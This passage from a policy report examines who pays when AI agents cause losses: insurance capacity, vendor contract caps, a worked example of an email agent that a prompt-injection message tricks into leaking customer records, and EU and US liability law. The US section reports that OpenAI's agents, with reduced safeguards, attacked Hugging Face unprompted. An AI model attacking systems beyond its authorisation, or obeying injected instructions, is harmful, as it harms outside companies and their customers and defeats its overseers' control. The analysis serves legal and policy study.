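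Using public money also raises a question of fairness. Governments compensate people injured by vaccines partly because vaccination protects everyone. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks what would justify using public funds to cover harms from a private technology whose public benefit is less clear. Tran adds that AI harms cross borders, while compensation rules and the strength of courts differ between countries. A US scheme might leave out a Kenyan or German company that lost data through an American model.

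CSIS suggests the sensible compromise of drafting the law now but setting the amounts only after insurers and regulators have collected loss data. The scheme would cost nothing unless a catastrophe happened, but businesses would know roughly what help to expect.

### China's measures

China has begun to use insurance to speed up AI adoption. On 2 March 2026, four government bodies, including the science ministry and the financial regulator, issued 20 guidelines on insuring new technology. They named AI as a priority and called for a national system of risk reserves, with pilot zones around Beijing, in the Yangtze River Delta and in the Greater Bay Area, which includes Hong Kong and Shenzhen.

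CSIS contrasts this with the United States, where state regulators have mostly been approving exclusions. The reserves could help to pay for a shared failure, but CSIS doesn't give their size or say who would draw on them first. The state-controlled insurer PICC already sells a policy for generative AI. It covers claims that AI-generated content infringes copyright, misuses someone's likeness or damages a reputation, so it would do little for a company whose agent leaked its customers' files.

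Chinese premiums for technology insurance reportedly grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with 7.4% for insurance generally. The 44% figure covers many technologies besides AI, and all of that growth came before the guidelines, so it isn't evidence that the guidelines work. Growth can also be a bad sign, because a state-controlled insurer under pressure to expand may charge too little. Underpricing leaves the public to make up the difference after a disaster and gives customers less reason to be careful.

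### What AI developers can buy for themselves

AI developers have trouble buying enough insurance even for lawsuits against them. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. Kalinich said at the time that the insurance industry didn't yet have enough capacity for companies that provide models. CSIS says a single large company can buy several billion dollars of cover for more familiar risks, such as damage to its property.

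Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, five times OpenAI's reported insurance limit, and is paying from its own funds. It has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements. The case did not involve security, but money spent on copyright claims isn't available to compensate the victims of an attack.

Both companies have reportedly explored setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to insure itself. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks. A captive can set money aside before a loss and buy reinsurance for part of the risk. The parent company bears the rest, which gives it a reason to be careful. Without reinsurance, a captive adds no money from outside the company.

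These amounts are small compared with the losses a shared failure could cause. If a flaw in an OpenAI model cost 10,000 customers $500,000 each, their losses would total $5 billion. Even if OpenAI were liable for all of it and its insurers paid the full $300 million, the insurance would cover $30,000 per customer. The other $470,000 would come from OpenAI's own funds or the customer's.

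## Whether suppliers or their customers bear the loss

Under its standard business contract, OpenAI would usually owe far less than that $470,000 per customer, so the customers would bear most of the loss.

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes to somebody else. If a supplier owes nothing when its AI agent leaks a customer's data, its expected claims for such leaks are zero, so it has no reason to buy cover for them. Its only financial reason to prevent them is the risk of losing business. The customer bears the loss and may recover part of it from its own cyber insurer. Neither insurer can set a sensible price until it knows how much of the loss the supplier would owe the customer.

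Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, use cars to show how much it matters who bears the loss. Drivers buy liability insurance because the law usually holds careless drivers liable for crashes. As software takes over the driving, more of the liability will move to manufacturers, and drivers will need less insurance even if the number of crashes stays the same.

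### What the contracts provide

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None, because the service comes "as is" | The service will match its documentation, and is otherwise "as is" |
| Most the provider owes | The customer's fees for the past 12 months | The customer's payments in the 12 months before the event |
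| Indirect losses, such as lost profits | Excluded | Excluded, unless OpenAI breaks its security or confidentiality promises or is grossly negligent |
| What can exceed the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct and the customer's unpaid bills |
| Claims the provider takes over | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer takes over | Those about its inputs and data, or about prohibited uses | Those about its own applications and content, or about uses that break the contract |

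OpenAI has since issued a version dated 1 January 2026. According to the monitoring service ConductAtlas, it has the same exceptions to the cap (*Exceptions to aggregate liability cap*, 2026) and still limits customers to recovering what they paid in the past year (*OpenAI Business Terms*).

The last two rows of the table describe indemnities, which are promises to pay when an outsider sues the other party. Neither provider offers one for a security failure. Both began offering them when business customers worried that AI-generated text or images might infringe copyright. By the end of 2023 Microsoft, Google, IBM and Adobe had made similar offers, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Anthropic's indemnity mostly concerns copyright, because it excludes patented inventions in a model's output and trademark claims over the use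 of output in trade.

OpenAI's exception for broken security promises is the closest thing to security protection. It lets a customer claim for lost profits, but the cap still applies. It probably wouldn't help with most prompt injections, because an attack can succeed without OpenAI breaking any promise about its own security.

The indemnities that customers give could cost more, because the cap doesn't limit them. Suppose a software company builds an assistant on OpenAI's model, the assistant leaks personal records, and the people affected sue OpenAI. The software company may have to pay OpenAI's legal costs and damages in full. Anthropic's customers take responsibility for claims related to their "inputs", and a malicious email that a customer's agent passes to Claude could count as one. The customer would argue that the email was the attacker's input, and it isn't clear who would win.

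OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, divide responsibility more explicitly for agents. Customers are responsible for the actions OpenAI's agentic features take and the content those features share on the customer's behalf. Customers must also set appropriate limits and supervise the agent. Holding the customer responsible is reasonable if it gives an agent access to a payroll database the agent doesn't need, but less so if the agent misuses access that its job requires.

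### A $5 million leak under a $200,000 cap

Suppose a logistics company pays a supplier $200,000 a year for an AI agent that answers email. A criminal sends a message with hidden instructions, and the agent leaks the company's customer records. The company spends $1 million on investigators, lawyers and breach notices, pays $2.5 million in compensation, and loses $1.5 million of business. Its contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees and excludes indirect losses.

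The company can't recover the lost business from the supplier. It can recover at most $200,000 of the other $3.5 million, and only if it shows that the supplier was negligent or broke the contract. If the supplier sold the agent "as is", it never promised that the agent would resist prompt injection.

In the table, the company's cyber policy pays 28% of the loss, the average share in the estimate that Trout and colleagues cite.

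| Outcome | Supplier | Cyber insurer | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier owes nothing | $0 | $1.4 million | $3.6 million |
| The supplier owes the capped amount | $200,000 | $1.4 million | $3.4 million |
| The supplier owes the full loss, without a cap | $5 million | $0 | $0 |

In the middle row, the insurer might claim the $200,000 towards what it paid out, which would leave the customer bearing $3.6 million of the loss again. The criminal legally owes the whole $5 million but will almost certainly never pay it.

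The cap also weakens the supplier's incentive to prevent leaks. If such a leak has a 2% chance of happening each year, the expected annual loss is $100,000, of which the supplier bears at most $4,000. A redesign that halves the chance for $20,000 a year would save $50,000 a year on average, but the supplier would save at most $2,000 of that, so it would need another reason to do the work. It could charge more for a safer agent, but only if customers can tell that it is safer, and attack tests don't show that reliably.

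An insurer could easily cover the supplier's capped liability, because the supplier would owe each customer at most $200,000. Even if every customer's agent failed on the same day, the total would be no more than about a year of the supplier's revenue. The customers and their insurers would bear any loss above the cap.

Suppliers have a good argument for caps on their liability. A supplier that earns $200,000 from a customer often can't see whether its agent handles lunch orders or medical records, and the customer decides what the agent can access. Large customers can try to negotiate a higher cap for sensitive work, but small ones usually have to accept the standard terms.

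### Air Canada and people outside the contract

A contract between two companies doesn't bind outsiders. The people whose records leaked can sue the logistics company, the supplier or both, and the cap doesn't limit what a court awards them.

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake held the company using the chatbot liable. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for the reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

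The ruling makes it harder for a deployer to blame its own software, but it came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts. Moffatt didn't sue the chatbot's supplier, so the tribunal had no reason to decide whether Air Canada could recover the money from the supplier. The case also involved an ordinary mistake rather than an attack. After a prompt injection, a court would have to decide what precautions against a deliberate attacker were reasonable, and a deployer that had limited its agent's access would have a better defence than Air Canada.

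### What the EU's new rules cover

The EU has gone furthest in making software suppliers pay. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product. The maker of a defective product must compensate an injured person even if the maker wasn't careless, and can't avoid this by contract.

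Several of its rules suit attacks on AI systems:

- A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, even if another company built it.
- The provider of a defective model inside the agent can be liable too, and the victim can claim the full amount from either company.
- A criminal's part in the damage doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes.
- A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that come from its own updates, or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update.
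- If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the victim may need to show only that a defect is likely, and the manufacturer then has to rebut it.

Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That would be hard to prove for prompt injection in general, since researchers have written about it for years, but a supplier might try this defence for an entirely new method of attack.

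The directive would nevertheless cover almost none of the $5 million loss. It compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't exclusively for professional use, and the destruction or corruption of non-professional data. A family could claim, for example, if a hijacked home assistant deleted their photographs. The logistics company can't claim because it isn't a natural person. The people whose records leaked can't claim for the leak itself, because the agent disclosed their data without destroying or corrupting it. They may have claims under data-protection law, which the directive leaves unchanged.

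The directive also doesn't cover money that an agent sends to a thief. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October that customers who give an agent their bank login details would bear the resulting losses. Such a customer could not recover the money from the bank or, under this directive, from the agent's supplier.

The rules will also take effect at different times in different countries, because a directive generally binds private companies only through national law. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed the necessary laws, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. The national laws will also differ on some points. Finland, for example, won't let manufacturers use the defence that a defect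 was undiscoverable.

Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones (Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)). Replacing the model in an existing assistant could count as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and the manufacturer hadn't foreseen the change in its original risk assessment. Suppliers replace models often, so many AI products could come under the directive fairly soon.

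A second proposal would have covered more of the commercial losses. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims, including companies, prove that somebody's fault had led an AI system to harm them. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a European Parliament debate in October in which Socialist and Green members asked for AI liability legislation again. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. But the AI Act mostly sets out what companies must do before and after they sell a system. If a company breaks it and is fined, the victim may get none of the money.

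### US cases and bills

US law on harm by agents is less settled, and the main test has become the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the agents were running with reduced safeguards and that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. No customer had deployed them, so OpenAI couldn't blame a deployer's poor choices.

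No court has yet decided what OpenAI owes. Hugging Face's chief executive said the company wouldn't sue for now and called for a change in US law (eNCA, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-access law. It is seeking an order to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, not damages (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit. A victory for the group could help establish that a developer is responsible for such an attack, but it wouldn't give insurers a figure for the cost.

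Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). As of April, Congress hadn't decided who is responsible for an AI disaster, and OpenAI was supporting a state bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. Stanciuc reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. His suggestion is compatible with OpenAI's support for the bill if the framework also limits what those companies owe.

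### Should developers owe more?

Weil and colleagues want the law to impose strict liability for some AI harms, which means that a developer would pay even if it had taken reasonable care. They would also require insurance for certain uses, because a small company that owes $5 million may simply go bankrupt. In the logistics example, strict liability without a cap would raise the supplier's expected cost from at most $4,000 to $100,000 a year. The supplier would then have a reason to pay $20,000 for the redesign, and an insurer would have something substantial to price. (Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would reward the redesign with a lower premium.)

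US courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, which are unusual and carry a high risk even when people take care. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs in this group because its risk to digital infrastructure can't be fully removed. The argument is strong when applied to a model that can break into other companies' systems, but weaker for an email assistant, which thousands of firms use daily and whose owners can restrict it.

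Opponents of supplier liability worry that it would hold back useful products. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, argues that software drove US growth partly because developers could disclaim liability, and that lawsuits could bring that growth to a dramatic halt. Ball would let companies divide foreseeable losses by contract. A provider might take on millions of dollars of a florist's risk but much less of a hospital's, and in exchange would be shielded from lawsuits.

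Some arithmetic supports Ball's preference for separate terms. If a supplier bore the full $100,000 and added the 40% loading from earlier, it would have to charge the logistics company another $140,000 a year, a price rise of 70%. The company might accept this because it would no longer bear the loss itself. But if the supplier charged every customer the same, a florist with $20,000 at stake would be paying mostly for other customers' risks.

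Contracts work less well for outsiders. Ball proposes that they include compensation for third parties, but the provider and its customer would negotiate the amount, and both would gain by keeping it low. A reader of the essay objected that the main dispute concerns injured people who have no contract with the developer. Hugging Face was in that position. Lawmakers could set minimum compensation, as Ball suggests they might set minimums for contracts generally, but that would restore much of the liability the shield removes.

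Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, raises two other objections to strict liability. It could discourage developers from publishing models for anyone to download, since they can't monitor or withdraw copies that others run. It could also push AI companies into their customers' markets. A developer that has to pay for harm caused by a customer's legal assistant may prefer to sell its own, so that it controls the safeguards and keeps the revenue.

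Liability can also fall on the wrong party. If a developer pays for every leak, a customer has less reason to restrict what its agent can open. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, suggests that leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, while companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm (Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026)). Under this approach, courts could make Microsoft bear most of the loss from a flaw like EchoLeak, which customers couldn't have prevented, but make a deployer bear most of the loss if it had let its agent open every file without good reason.

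Dividing a loss this way is difficult because it requires evidence about each failure, and the division would remain uncertain until courts had decided a fair number of cases. Lior thinks courts can sometimes infer fault without examining the model, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. Fault is less clear when a file leaks, because the model, the supplier's filter and the customer's permissions may all have contributed. An insurer could more easily price a simple rule that made the supplier pay the first $1 million of any such loss than a fairer rule that depended on who was at fault.
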